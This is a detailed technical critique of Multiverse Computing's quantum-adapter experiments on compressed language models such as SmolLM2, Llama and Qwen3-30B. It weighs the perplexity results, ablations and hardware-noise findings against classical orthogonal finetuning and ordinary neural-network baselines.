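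The company has continued to use the same design. Aizpurua Altuna reported in June that deleting one transformer block from a model raised its perplexity from 35.31, the same as the compressed SmolLM2's, to 41.8. Putting a quantum component in the gap, along with a classical network that shrinks its input, lowered perplexity to 37.6, reversing about 65% of the increase.

### Larger blocks repair more

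The team trained adapters at all 210 sites with ten different block sizes. The table shows five of them, all with the sign rule that a quantum processor would need:

| Block size | Qubits | Added parameters | Perplexity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 2 | 189,000 | 34.68 | 6% |
| 16 by 16 | 4 | 948,000 | 34.01 | 12% |
| 64 by 64 | 6 | 3.98 million | 32.88 | 22% |
| 256 by 256 | 8 | 20.8 million | 31.25 | 36% |
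| Full width | 9 or 10 | 39.8 million | 29.94 | 48% |

"Full width" means one block covers the whole activation vector, which has 384 to 896 entries depending on the site. Ordinary computers calculated all these perplexities without simulated noise. Only the 4 by 4 blocks, which close about 6% of the gap, produce circuits short enough to run on the IBM processor.

Perplexity improves steadily with block size, as the preprint's abstract says, but the number of parameters also rises, by a factor of about 210 from the first row to the last. The sweep therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from mixing more entries together and how much from training more parameters. Per parameter, the 4 by 4 blocks reduce perplexity about 25 times as much as the full-width ones.

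The group found similar diminishing returns in a separate experiment with a single adapter in the compressed model. An adapter made of 2-by-2 blocks, with 288 parameters in total, lowered perplexity by about 0.25%. An adapter made of one 576-by-576 block, with 165,600 parameters, lowered it by about 1.6%, so 575 times as many parameters produced about six times the reduction.

The team also trained 1,024-by-1,024 blocks, the natural size for ten qubits. These blocks are wider than any of SmolLM2's activation vectors, so the extra parameters had nothing to act on. This version had 110 million parameters, but its perplexity was 30.05, slightly worse than that of the full-width version with 39.8 million.

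The full-width adapters also add back about as many parameters as the compression removed, bringing the total to about 134.6 million. The repaired model has a perplexity of 29.94, compared with 24.10 for the uncompressed original.

Adapters with 4 by 4 blocks throughout the damaged SmolLM2 lowered perplexity by 1.8%, whereas 192 adapters in the intact Llama lowered it by 5.45%. This is surprising because SmolLM2's adapters had more than ten times as many parameters as Llama's, relative to model size. SmolLM2 should also have gained more if the adapters mainly repaired damage.

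The training text may explain the difference. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the developers trained the 135-million-parameter version on FineWeb-Edu, filtered DCLM, FineMath, InfiMM-WebMath, Cosmopedia and computer code. Essentially the same sources supplied about two-thirds of the adapters' training text. SmolLM2 had therefore already been trained on this kind of material, whereas Llama may have had more to regain after its instruction training. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the models differ in many other ways, but it fits the suspicion that much of Llama's gain comes from adapting to the text.

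### Equal quality with half the parameters

The team writes that orthogonal adapters use about 50% fewer parameters than unconstrained matrices and reach "comparable perplexity". It concludes that the constraint acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting accidental details in the training data and so improves its performance on new text.

An orthogonal block with n rows has n(n − 1)/2 parameters, about half the n² of an unconstrained one. At full width, the unconstrained matrices reach a perplexity of 27.07 with 79.7 million parameters, while the orthogonal ones with the sign rule reach a worse perplexity of 29.94 with 39.8 million. The difference of 2.87 points is about a quarter of the increase in perplexity caused by compression.

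On WikiText, the orthogonal blocks do worse than unconstrained blocks of the same size at every size the team tested, with or without the sign rule. This suggests that the constraint does not work as a regulariser, since a regulariser should have made them do better.

The next table pairs versions with similar numbers of parameters, because comparing versions with the same block size doesn't show which design makes better use of its parameters. "Correct signs" refers to orthogonal blocks calculated exactly, without the sign rule.

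| Parameters, orthogonal | Sign rule | Correct signs | Parameters, unconstrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 948,000 | 34.01 | 33.91 | 1.01 million | 33.79 |
| 1.96 million | 33.50 | 33.34 | 2.02 million | 33.25 |
| 3.98 million | 32.88 | 32.47 | 4.04 million | 32.47 |
| 20.8 million | 31.25 | 30.25 | 17.5 million | 30.15 |
| 39.8 million | 29.94 | 27.97 | 41.8 million | 28.83 |

Unconstrained matrices outperform the sign-rule adapters in every row, including by 1.10 points with fewer parameters in the fourth. The claim of equal quality at half the parameters therefore does not hold for the sign-rule adapters, the only version that a quantum processor could run.

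Orthogonality does less harm than the sign rule. With correct signs, the orthogonal adapters roughly match unconstrained ones with similar numbers of parameters, and at full width they do better. The full-width comparison overstates their advantage, because blocks of 256 don't divide these vectors evenly, and more than a quarter of the 41.8 million unconstrained parameters act on empty positions. Still, an orthogonal matrix seems to be a reasonable way to use a limited number of parameters on an ordinary computer.

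With 4 by 4 blocks, the sign rule does not measurably raise perplexity, which is 34.68 with the rule and 34.73 with correct signs. The rule raises perplexity by 1.00 point at eight qubits and by 1.97 at full width, probably because each output of a large block can mix hundreds of inputs, so the input in the same position is a poor guide to the output's sign. The rule is a small problem for the circuits that the team ran, but the team hopes to run larger ones, where the problem is bigger.

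Another advantage of unconstrained matrices is that each can be merged into the weight matrix behind it. The compressed SmolLM2 seems to have ordinary weight matrices, only smaller than the original ones, because matrices with its layer widths add up to almost exactly 94.8 million parameters with the rest of the model. If so, merging the full-width unconstrained adapters would add no parameters and would give a purely classical model with 94.8 million parameters and a perplexity of 27.07. The version with the sign rule has 134.6 million parameters and a perplexity of 29.94.

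### The "83% recovery"

The abstract reports an "83% recovery of compression-induced degradation". Most readers would take this to mean that the adapters repaired 83% of the damage, but on WikiText, the test behind the preprint's other perplexity results, the best sign-rule version repaired 48%. The number matches the result on LAMBADA, the last-word test:

| Test | Original | Compressed | Full-width adapters |
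|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 24.10 | 35.29 | 29.94 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 25.42 | 272.18 | 46.20 |
| HellaSwag | 43.0% | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| TriviaQA | 11.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| BoolQ | 43.0% | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 22.9% | 23.3% |

LAMBADA perplexity fell from 272.18 to 46.20, a drop of 83%. Matching the original model would have required a drop of 91%. The repair closed about 92% of the gap between the compressed model and the original, so the abstract understates the recovery on this test.

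Neither percentage gives a good sense of scale, because perplexity grows exponentially with the average penalty per word. On LAMBADA, the original model on average gave the correct last word a probability of 3.9%, the compressed model 0.37% and the repaired model 2.2%. The adapters reversed about 75% of the increase in penalty caused by compression on LAMBADA and 43% on WikiText.

The improvement on LAMBADA is large by any of these measures, but it isn't typical. The adapters recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy on HellaSwag and a fifth on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. BoolQ can't measure recovery because the original model does worse than the compressed one, and all three versions score close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. The MMLU scores are slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

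All the results in the last column come from full-width adapters at 210 sites, which no quantum processor has run. The 83% therefore comes from a classical calculation of what such adapters would do with perfect hardware and no shot noise. Multiverse Computing's May announcement covers only Llama and omits the figure. In the preprint's abstract, the figure follows a sentence about execution on IBM's processor, so a reader could easily assume that it was obtained there.

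### Learned and random matrices

To check whether the adapter's training matters, the team replaced the learned adapter at one feed-forward matrix in layer 9 of the compressed SmolLM2 with untrained matrices.

| Matrix in front of the frozen weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 35.21 |
| Identity | 35.27 |
| Random sign changes | 35.27 |
| Learned orthogonal matrix | 34.89 |
| Random numbers, not orthogonal | 38.38 |
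| Random orthogonal matrix | 38.93 |
| Random permutation | 41.59 |

Only the learned matrix improved the model. It lowered perplexity by 0.38 compared with the identity, while a random orthogonal matrix raised it by 3.66. This shows that the improvement depends on the learned values.

There was little reason to expect the random matrices to help. The frozen weights depend on each entry of the activation vector being in a particular position, and a random matrix scrambles the entries while the rest of the model cannot adapt. In their November experiment, by contrast, Amoussou and colleagues fixed the quantum circuits at random angles but trained the classical parts around them. With the same seed, perplexity was 9.077, compared with 9.230 when they trained the circuits too. Random circuits can evidently be as useful as trained ones if a later part of the model can be trained to use their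 output.

The row for random sign changes contains no information. These matrices only reverse the signs of some entries, and the sign rule then restores the original signs. The output always equals the input, so the result is the same as the identity's and doesn't vary between the three seeds.

The identity shouldn't change the model either, but perplexity is 0.06 higher with it than with no adapter. Rounding or a small difference in the evaluation could explain this. The preprint also gives the compressed model's perplexity as 35.21, 35.29 and 35.31 in different places. These discrepancies are smaller than the learned adapter's gain, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a tenth of a point. The preprint reports a standard deviation for the random matrices but only a single value for the learned one.

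The ablation compares trained adapters with untrained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality or of anything quantum. That would require a comparison with a trained classical adapter of about the same size, as it would for Llama.

### The arithmetic answers

The preprint lists four questions that a SmolLM2 with a quantum adapter answered on real hardware:

| Question | Original | Compressed | On the quantum processor |
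|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 6 | "54 × 6 = 312" | "6 × 6 = 36" | "9 times 6 is 54" |
| 2 + 2 | Correct | Never reaches 4 | "we get 4" |
| 2 + 9 | Correct | "2 + 3 = 5" | "2 + 9 = 11" |
| Largest organ | Correct | "The heart" | "The liver" |

The processor computed only one adapter in these runs. In three of the four cases, the adapted model only regained an answer that the original model already gave. The fourth, 9 × 6, is the only hardware example of the abstract's "correct answers to questions that both classical baselines fail". The team counts "the liver" as correct, though the largest organ is the skin and the liver is only the largest internal organ.

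The other examples come from the version with adapters at all 210 sites, which ran on ordinary computers. It answered six arithmetic questions that the team says both the original and the compressed model got wrong: 2 + 2, 7 × 6, 7 × 4, 13 + 6, 22 − 14 and the square root of 169. The original's answer to 13 + 6 was 29, for example. But the list of hardware examples marks the original's answer to 2 + 2 as correct. The original's answers may vary from one attempt to the next, but the preprint gives no repeated trials for these questions.

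The original SmolLM2 is poor at arithmetic. It scores 1.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, according to Hugging Face's model page. Beating it on a sum is therefore not hard, and an improvement on questions like these could easily be luck.

The team is cautious about explaining why arithmetic seems to gain the most. One possible reason is that 6% of the adapters' training text was mathematical, although the original model was also trained on mathematical text. Another is that about 12% of the adapters' training text consisted of conversations and questions with answers. The preprint refers to the standard version of SmolLM2, which its developers trained to continue text, and they offer a separate version for following instructions. After training on conversations and answered questions, a model may answer "What is 2 + 2?" directly where the original rambles, even if its ability to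 add hasn't changed.

Improvements in sums are also easier to spot than improvements in an explanation of photosynthesis, because a short numerical answer is either right or wrong. This makes them more likely to appear in a list of examples.

A fuller test would be easy to run, since an ordinary computer could ask each version of the model all 81 products of two numbers from 1 to 9 many times. Giving the uncompressed SmolLM2 the same additional training would then show whether the adapted model beats it because of the adapters or the training text.

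## Whether the quantum hardware contributes to the gain

The drop in Llama's perplexity doesn't depend on the quantum processor. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026), the preprint on the Llama experiment, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the two-qubit circuits are "classically simulable", meaning that an ordinary computer can feasibly calculate their results. They describe the run on the IBM machine as "a hardware-feasibility demonstration, not a claim of computational advantage".

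An error-free processor with an unlimited number of shots would return exactly the sizes that an ordinary computer gets by multiplying each slice by its block. The ordinary computer already has the slices and blocks because it needs them to prepare the circuit.

The reported perplexity of 8.752 comes from an ordinary calculation that didn't use the quantum processor, so the whole gain was achieved without it. The team also trained the adapter on exact values, so any hardware error moves the output away from what training optimised. An error can still correct a single answer by luck, but there is no reason to expect errors to improve the model on average.

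In the team's simulations, noise made the models worse. For Llama with one adapter, it cancelled about 6% of the gain. For SmolLM2 with 4 by 4 blocks at all 210 sites, where errors can build up from layer to layer, it cancelled more than a third. Perplexity rose from 34.68 to 34.92, compared with 35.31 for the compressed model. (The team gives the increase as 0.02, but its two figures differ by 0.24.) Another simulation of SmolLM2 with 4 by 4 blocks, using only 1,024 shots per circuit, gave a perplexity of 45.50, far worse than having no adapters.

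### Orthogonal finetuning, the classical counterpart

Without the sign rule, the adapter is an existing classical method called orthogonal finetuning, or OFT. Zeju Qiu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. Finetuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. OFT leaves a weight matrix W frozen and multiplies it by a trained orthogonal matrix Q, so the layer computes

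$$y = WQx$$

Q consists of independent blocks produced by the Cayley transform, as in the quantum adapter. For a vector with d entries and blocks of size b, Q has d(b − 1)/2 parameters, which gives the same 6,144 for Llama.

The blocks are also the same. Qiu and colleagues start from a skew-symmetric matrix S and define R = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹. Their layer applies the mirrored matrix, Rᵀ, to the input. Mirroring changes S to −S, and the two factors can be multiplied in either order, so

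$$R^{T} = (I - S)(I + S)^{-1}$$

With S = K/2, this is exactly the adapter's formula. Any values that the Llama team's training produced for the K matrices therefore also define an OFT layer. What differs is how the two methods treat the signs of the output:

| | OFT with 4 by 4 blocks | Quantum adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters at this site | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Signs of the output | Calculated by the rotation | Copied from the input |
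| After training | Can be merged into the weights | Remains a separate step |
| Extra computation per token | None once merged | 1,024 small multiplications or 16 packed quantum circuits |

The sign rule also removes the property OFT was designed to preserve. The weights that produce one output number can be pictured as an arrow, and an orthogonal matrix rotates all the arrows in a layer together without changing the angles between them. Qiu and colleagues argue that these angles hold much of what a network has learned, so preserving them protects the model during further training. Copying the input's signs isn't a rotation, so the quantum adapter isn't guaranteed to preserve the angles.

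Qiu and colleagues first tested OFT on image generators. After training on a few photographs of a subject, the generator produced images that resembled the subject slightly more closely with OFT than with LoRA, scoring 0.632 against 0.613 on one measure of similarity. In 2025, *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* introduced OFTv2, which made the method practical for large language models. The original software multiplied the large matrices W and Q together at every training step. OFTv2 applies Q to the activation vector and then multiplies the result by W, as the quantum adapter does. This gives the same output with much less computation, making training up to ten times faster and reducing memory use to about a third.

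The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2 using OFTv2 and reached a perplexity of 6.14 with 17.65 million trained parameters, compared with 6.63 for LoRA with 39.98 million. These results can't be compared with the 8.752 for Llama 3.1, because the model is different and the training used WikiText itself, but they show that a classical adapter of the same kind already worked on a Llama model.

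OFT is still in use. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (February 2026) builds on the same block-diagonal Cayley form to combine several finetuned models into one. OFT is also included in a widely available Hugging Face library, whose documentation page, *OFT*, gives 4 as an example block size and explains how to choose the layers and weight matrices to adapt. With a few settings, a user could train 6,144 OFT parameters in front of the same value projection in Llama and then merge them into the model.

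The Llama preprint's 30 references include LoRA and a 2019 paper on orthogonal constraints in neural networks, but not OFT. Readers who don't know OFT could therefore overestimate how much of the adapter's design is new.

The team's orthogonal adapters with correct signs are OFT layers, so the team has in effect tested OFT on SmolLM2. With 4 by 4 blocks, these adapters did almost exactly as well as the sign-rule adapters, so a purely classical, mergeable adapter achieved nearly all of the improvement on that model. The team reports no such run for Llama.

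### Entanglement in the trained blocks

The team also analysed how much entanglement the trained gates can create. Two qubits are entangled if their combined state can't be described by giving a separate state for each one. All 1,024 blocks in the Llama adapter can entangle their two qubits, and the median block has about 21% of the entangling power of a CNOT, a standard two-qubit gate.

Whether the matrix is entangling makes no difference to an ordinary computer, which needs sixteen multiplications either way. Nearly any rotation of four numbers is an entangling gate when the numbers are assigned to two qubits. The entanglement stays within each pair of qubits and ends with the measurement, so it can't link different slices or tokens.

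The team also treats the whole adapter as one operation on 12 qubits, where ten label the slice and two hold its contents. It reports that the adapter reaches the maximum "operator Schmidt rank" of 16 between the two groups. This rank is the smallest number of 4 by 4 matrices whose weighted sums can produce all the blocks. A 4 by 4 matrix has sixteen entries, so sixteen matrices are always enough, and 1,024 different rotations will almost always need all sixteen. Random blocks had the same rank in the team's comparison, so the result reveals little about what the adapter learned. The processor never ran the 12-qubit operation, only separate two-qubit circuits.

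One way to test whether entanglement matters would be to limit each block to a separate rotation of each qubit. This would leave two parameters per block, or 2,048 in total. If perplexity got worse, the cause could equally be the missing entanglement or the smaller number of parameters. A fair test would need another set of classical adapters with 2,048 parameters.

### Replacing eight transformer blocks in Qwen3-30B

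The company's follow-up from November, by Amoussou and colleagues, includes several controls that the Llama experiment lacks. Its quantum component is much larger and takes the place of part of the model, whereas the Llama adapter was an addition. In the main experiment, the researchers removed eight consecutive transformer blocks from the 48 in Qwen3-30B and put a single quantum module in the gap. For each token, the module works like this:

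1. A mixer blends all 2,048 entries of the activation vector, and a mathematical function then limits each result to between −1 and 1.
2. The software cuts the result into 32 slices of 64 entries and gives each slice its own eight-qubit circuit.
3. Each entry sets the angle of one gate. A circuit has four rounds with two such gates per qubit, enough for 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 entries. Every round also has gates with trained angles, some of which entangle neighbouring qubits.
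4. Measurements give 64 averages per circuit. A trained table of weights, called the readout, combines them into 64 new entries.
5. A second mixer blends the entries from all the circuits, and the model adds the result to the activation vector.

Only 1,920 of the module's 145,281 trained parameters are angles of the circuits' own gates.

The researchers first trained the module to reproduce the combined effect of the missing transformer blocks on recorded activation vectors. They then trained it on next-word prediction for 20,000 steps with the rest of the model frozen. Graphics processors simulated the circuits exactly throughout training, which is easy because a state of eight qubits has only 256 amplitudes.

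The removed transformer blocks contain about 5 billion parameters, or 16.33% of the model. Simply deleting them would save just as much, so what matters is how well the module makes up for their loss. The researchers compared it with a version that has only the mixers and with an ordinary neural network of about the same size:

| Version of Qwen3-30B | Trained parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
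|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 8.672 | 14.305 |
| Eight transformer blocks deleted | none | 9.659 | 15.459 |
| Mixers only | 8,193 | 8.837 | 14.543 |
| Quantum module | 145,281 | 8.748 | 14.310 |
| Ordinary neural network | 142,537 | 8.562 | 14.238 |

With the quantum module, perplexity is 0.9% higher than the original model's on WikiText and practically the same on C4. Accuracy fell more, by about three percentage points on both LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The module processes each token separately, so it can't replace the attention layers that moved information between tokens.

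The mixers alone reversed 83% of the damage on WikiText, and the full module reversed 92%. When the researchers kept the circuits but removed the readout, perplexity was 8.850, no better than with the mixers alone. The circuits therefore made little difference by themselves at this location. The ordinary network beat both the quantum module and the unmodified model, though the unmodified model had received no extra training. Most of the comparisons are based on one training run each, but a second run of the quantum module gave a similar perplexity of 8.762.

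### The November runs on the quantum processor

The hardware runs used the same San Sebastián processor as the Llama experiment. The researchers ran up to 14 of the eight-qubit circuits side by side on 112 qubits, so the 32 circuits for one token took three submissions of about 1.5 minutes each.

Measured values differed from the exact ones by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is about six times what shot noise alone would cause, so gate and measurement errors caused most of the difference. With the hardware values, the model's most probable next token matched the unmodified model's at all 15 positions for one prompt and at 13 of 15 for the other. The exact simulation gave the same number of matches for each prompt.

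To check whether the trained module uses its circuits, the researchers replaced the circuits' outputs with their inputs and left everything else unchanged. Only one match remained for one prompt, and none for the other. The module therefore depends on the values the circuits compute, but a simulation can supply those values just as well.

Hardware noise reduced the module's benefit in this design too. In a simulation with a simple noise model, WikiText perplexity was 6.4% worse than without noise and only 1.4% better than after deleting the eight transformer blocks. Noise removed about four-fifths of the benefit. The real effect could be larger, because the processor's errors were about twice as large as this noise model predicts.

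### Switching off the quantum features

The circuits are easier to study where the model needs a replacement, such as at the important transformer block near the start of Qwen3-30B. Deleting that block gave a WikiText perplexity of 11.941. Replacing it with the full module lowered this to 9.309 on average, while the mixers alone averaged 12.787 over three training runs. In one run, removing only the readout raised perplexity slightly, from 9.230 to 9.508, so most of the improvement came from the circuits.

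This shows that circuits can do useful work in a language model, but not that they need to be quantum to do it. The researchers tested this by changing the circuits and training the rest of the module as before:

| Version | Training runs | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quantum module | 3 | 9.230 to 9.387 | 15.001 to 15.208 |
| Entanglement switched off | 2 | 8.994 and 9.002 | 14.369 and 14.402 |
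| Circuits frozen at their initial angles | 1 | 9.039 | 14.389 |
| Circuits frozen at random angles | 1 | 9.077 | 14.449 |
| Ordinary neural network | 3 | 8.972 to 9.031 | 14.289 to 14.351 |

All the altered circuits did better than the full module. The researchers switched off entanglement by setting the angles of all the entangling gates to zero. Each qubit then evolves independently, and a circuit's state can be described with 16 amplitudes instead of 256. The averages for single qubits become fairly simple trigonometric functions of the entries fed into them, and the averages for pairs are products of the single-qubit averages. An ordinary computer can evaluate these formulas directly, however many qubits there are. With the same seed, the version without entanglement had a perplexity on WikiText about 3% lower than the full module's.

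The gates don't need training either, because the readout can learn to combine the varied curved functions that a fixed circuit produces. It isn't clear why keeping the gates fixed works better than training them along with the readout. Training the gates may make it harder for the readout to learn, because the values it combines keep shifting.

The ordinary network beat the full module by 2.9 to 6.7% in all nine comparisons, which covered three training runs and three texts. When the researchers replaced longer stretches of the model, the network was also ahead in nearly every perplexity comparison. It wasn't consistently ahead on question-answering tests, where the two often scored about the same.

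In the control experiments, each version with a frozen circuit was trained only once, and the researchers don't use the results to rank the altered circuits against one another. They also didn't test the closest classical match to the quantum module, a component made of trigonometric functions with the same number of parameters. But their conclusion doesn't require a precise ranking, because the benefit can't be attributed to trained, entangled circuits if circuits without training or entanglement do at least as well.

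### What this means for the Llama adapter

The November results can't be assumed to hold for Llama, because the Llama adapter has two-qubit circuits, loads its data into amplitudes and has no trained readout to make use of arbitrary circuit outputs. Its trained angles almost certainly matter, and freezing its rotations at random values would probably damage the model, as random matrices did in SmolLM2.

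They matter in the same way on an ordinary computer, though. The November experiment is relevant mainly because it shows that a hybrid model's improvement can easily come from something other than its quantum features. The full module clearly beat both deleting the module and using the mixers alone. This could have looked like evidence that the quantum circuits helped, and only the comparisons with altered circuits and an ordinary network showed that it wasn't.

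The Llama experiment has no comparable controls. Three versions of the same adapter would separate the possible causes: OFT, the adapter with the sign rule on an ordinary computer, and the adapter on the quantum processor. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the sign rule, and comparing the last two the effect of the hardware. The team has made only the second comparison, and only with simulated hardware.

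### Quantum-generated training data in Quasar 1.1

A quantum processor could also contribute indirectly, by producing text that helps train another model. Multiverse Computing says it did this for Quasar 1.1 438B, the coding model it released in September 2026. The company started with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in which each layer contains 256 small networks called experts. It kept 148 experts per layer and retrained the model to recover the performance lost by removing the others.

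The hybrid model that generated part of the retraining text was a version of Qwen3-30B with a quantum component in place of one-sixth of its layers. It generated the text using both the San Sebastián processor and a simulation of that processor's noise. The November experiment replaced the same proportion, eight of 48 transformer blocks.

The company reports gains of 6.2% on HLE and 4.3% on GPQA, two sets of expert-level questions, and 4.6% on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Answers on another group of tests also became 37.6% shorter on average. However, the company attributes these changes to retraining on a broader dataset that also included reasoning examples, general knowledge, and records of models using software tools. It doesn't say how much of the dataset came from the hybrid model, or how much of the hybrid model's data came from the processor.

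The quantum processor probably produced only a small share of the text. At the speed reported in November, each token took three submissions of 1.5 minutes each, so the processor could produce only about 320 tokens a day, or fewer than 10,000 in a month of continuous operation. If the total was substantial, the simulation must have produced most of it, unless the company had a much faster way of using the hardware.

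The hybrid's text may also have been similar to ordinary Qwen3 text. In the November experiment, the version with eight replaced transformer blocks, without hardware noise, had the same most likely next token as the unmodified model about 84% of the time. Noise would add more differences, but there is no obvious reason why they would make the text better training material.

Multiverse Computing reports no test that isolates the effect of the quantum-generated data. A suitable test would retrain the same pruned model twice, once with the hybrid's text and once with text the unmodified Qwen3-30B wrote in response to the same prompts, keeping all other data the same. A third run with text from an exactly simulated hybrid would show whether hardware noise has any effect. Without these comparisons, the benchmark gains aren't evidence that quantum-generated data helps.

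### Accuracy and energy in a study of quantum finetuning

*Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compared a quantum component on real hardware with classical methods. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers work at IonQ, which makes quantum computers, and QuantumBasel, a Swiss quantum computing centre. They used an existing language model to turn each sentence into a vector, reduced the vector with a trained classical layer and passed the result to a quantum circuit for the final decision. They trained the circuits in a simulation that included noise, then ran them on IonQ's 36-qubit Forte Enterprise computer.

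| Qubits | Exact simulation | Quantum processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.03% | 87.6% |
| 12 | 90.48% | 86.0% |
| 14 | 91.35% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 91.97% | 88.8% |
| 18 | 92.06% | 90.8% |

The processor did worse than the exact simulation at every circuit size. Two standard classical methods, a support vector classifier and logistic regression, scored 89.56% and 89.06% on vectors from the same language model. Of the circuits run on the processor, only the 18-qubit one beat them. An additional filter raised its score to 91.2%, but the researchers chose the filter's settings using the test reviews, so they treat that result as an upper bound.

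The abstract's figure of about 24% fewer errors than the best classical method comes from the exact simulation. On the processor, the reduction was 15.7% with the filter and about 12% without it.

Even the 12% is uncertain, because the hardware test had only 250 reviews and the difference between 90.8% and 89.56% amounts to about three of them. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, larger than the 1.24-point difference. The classical scores can't come from one run on those 250 reviews, because each review changes accuracy by 0.4 points and 89.56% isn't a multiple of 0.4%. They could be averages over several runs or come from a larger set. The study doesn't include a small classical neural network, although such a network was the strongest competitor in the November experiment.

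Knitter and colleagues measured the electricity the quantum computer used to run circuits with 10 to 28 qubits. Energy per circuit rose roughly linearly with the number of qubits. On an Nvidia graphics processor, the energy needed for a full simulation grew exponentially, in line with the number of amplitudes. Extending the two trends suggests that the quantum computer would become more energy-efficient than the graphics processor at around 34 qubits, beyond the sizes they measured.

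This break-even point is between two ways of running the same quantum circuit. The comparison leaves out logistic regression, which reaches similar accuracy to the quantum classifier with little more than a weighted sum. The researchers describe full simulation as a kind of "worst case" for classical computing and note that tensor networks can simulate shallow circuits like theirs more efficiently. They expect quantum hardware to use less energy than tensor networks too at larger sizes, but they didn't measure this.

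Multiverse Computing doesn't report any energy measurements, but simulating its adapter doesn't take the resources that large quantum simulations do. A 34-qubit state has about 17 billion amplitudes, while each of the adapter's two-qubit states has four.

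## What larger circuits would need and what they could add

Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger blocks to bring larger gains. In their noise-free calculations for SmolLM2, perplexity fell from 34.68 with 4 by 4 blocks to 29.94 at full width. But every run on real hardware used 4 by 4 blocks, because the circuits for larger blocks are too long for today's processors.

### Why the hardware runs stop at two qubits

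The team used exact compilation, which means that the circuit performs the trained rotation exactly, apart from hardware errors. A general rotation has 6 parameters for two qubits, 28 for three, 120 for four and 496 for five, so each added qubit multiplies the number by more than four. Each gate has at most a few adjustable angles, so the number of gates has to grow at a similar rate.

To see what this does to the model, the team simulated SmolLM2 with noisy adapters at all 210 sites. It used the San Sebastián processor's error rates and 1,024 shots per circuit:

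| Qubits | Block size | CZ gates | SX gates | Chance of a gate error per shot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 by 4 | 4 | 20 | 1.2% | 45.50 |
| 3 | 8 by 8 | 45 | 188 | 11.9% | 1,189 |
| 4 | 16 by 16 | 273 | 992 | 51.8% | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 32 by 32 | 1,331 | 4,526 | 96.9% | 49 million |
| 8 | 256 by 256 | 91,000 | 306,846 | almost 100% | 82 million |

The error column follows from the gate counts. If an SX gate fails with probability p₁ and a CZ gate with probability p₂, a shot with N₁ SX gates and N₂ CZ gates contains at least one error with probability

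$$\lambda = 1 - (1-p_1)^{N_1}(1-p_2)^{N_2}$$

The CZ gates matter most. They make up 17% of the gates in the two-qubit circuit but cause 59% of its gate errors.

A modest share of faulty shots can distort the vector considerably because the reconstruction takes square roots. Suppose a gate error makes all outcomes equally likely. With three qubits, an outcome that should never occur then appears in about 1.5% of shots (the 11.9% that are faulty, divided by eight). The square root of 1.5% is 0.12, so an entry that should be zero is reconstructed at about a third of 0.35, the typical size in a vector of eight entries. With four qubits, it is reconstructed at about 70% of the typical size. The next adapter then takes the distorted vector as input and distorts it further.

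At four qubits, the noisy model can no longer predict text. It does worse than a model that gave each of SmolLM2's roughly 49,000 tokens the same probability, which would probably have a perplexity per word between a few hundred thousand and about a million.

The preprint's abstract describes the change between two and three qubits as a "sharp noise–expressivity phase transition". The change looks sharp mainly because qubits come in whole numbers and adding the third multiplies the number of CZ gates by eleven. The simulation also had noise at 210 sites, while each hardware run computed a single adapter. A single noisy three-qubit adapter would probably do much less harm, but the team does not report simulating one.

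More qubits aren't necessarily an obstacle if the circuit uses few gates. In November, Amoussou and colleagues ran eight-qubit circuits on the same processor with only 28 two-qubit gates each, because they chose a short pattern of gates first and then trained its angles. The Llama team trained a general matrix first and then had to find gates to implement it. To keep gate errors in larger, exactly compiled circuits as low as in two-qubit ones, error rates would have to fall by a factor of about 10 for three qubits, 60 for four and 290 for five.

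### Two results for the same two-qubit adapters

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how much noise harms the two-qubit version. Its text reports a perplexity of 34.92 and cites the noise table, but the table lists 45.50. The team also gives the rise in perplexity as 0.02 points, although 34.92 is a rise of 0.24.

The number of shots may explain most of the gap between the perplexities of 34.92 and 45.50. The table's simulation, which produced the 45.50, used 1,024 shots, while the preprint gives no shot count for the 34.92. In the separate test with adapters in nine layers, shot noise added 0.78 to perplexity at 1,024 shots, 0.05 at 8,192 and 0.02 at 16,384. With 210 adapters, it added 10.82 at 1,024 shots. If the noise's effect with 210 adapters shrank in the same proportions, perplexity would be about 35.4 at 8,192 shots and 35.0 at 16,384.

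The figure of 34.92 therefore looks like the result of a simulation with at least 16,384 shots, or of one without shot noise. This estimate is rough because it relies on differences of a few hundredths of a point. It also doesn't explain how the effect of gate and readout errors, which don't shrink with more shots, could fit within the same 0.24 points. Resolving this would require the team's simulation settings.

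The hardware runs used 8,192 shots. The estimate for that shot count is 35.4, no better than the compressed model's 35.31 without adapters. If the estimate is right, running all 210 adapters on the processor with that many shots would bring no gain, even with two-qubit circuits.

It also affects the comparison with three qubits. The 35-fold increase in perplexity reported in the text compares a noise-free value with one that includes both gate errors and heavy shot noise. Compared with the two-qubit result at the same number of shots, the increase is 26-fold. Performance still collapses, but the table doesn't show how much of the increase comes from gate errors and how much from too few shots.

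### Approximate compilation

To go beyond two qubits, the team proposes approximate compilation. An ordinary computer picks a short pattern of gates with adjustable angles, then tunes the angles until the circuit's matrix is as close as possible to the trained one. The resulting circuit is slightly inexact, but on a noisy processor it can give a better answer than an exact circuit with ten times as many gates. The search has to run only once for each block because the trained blocks don't change, whereas the gates that load the slice differ for every token.

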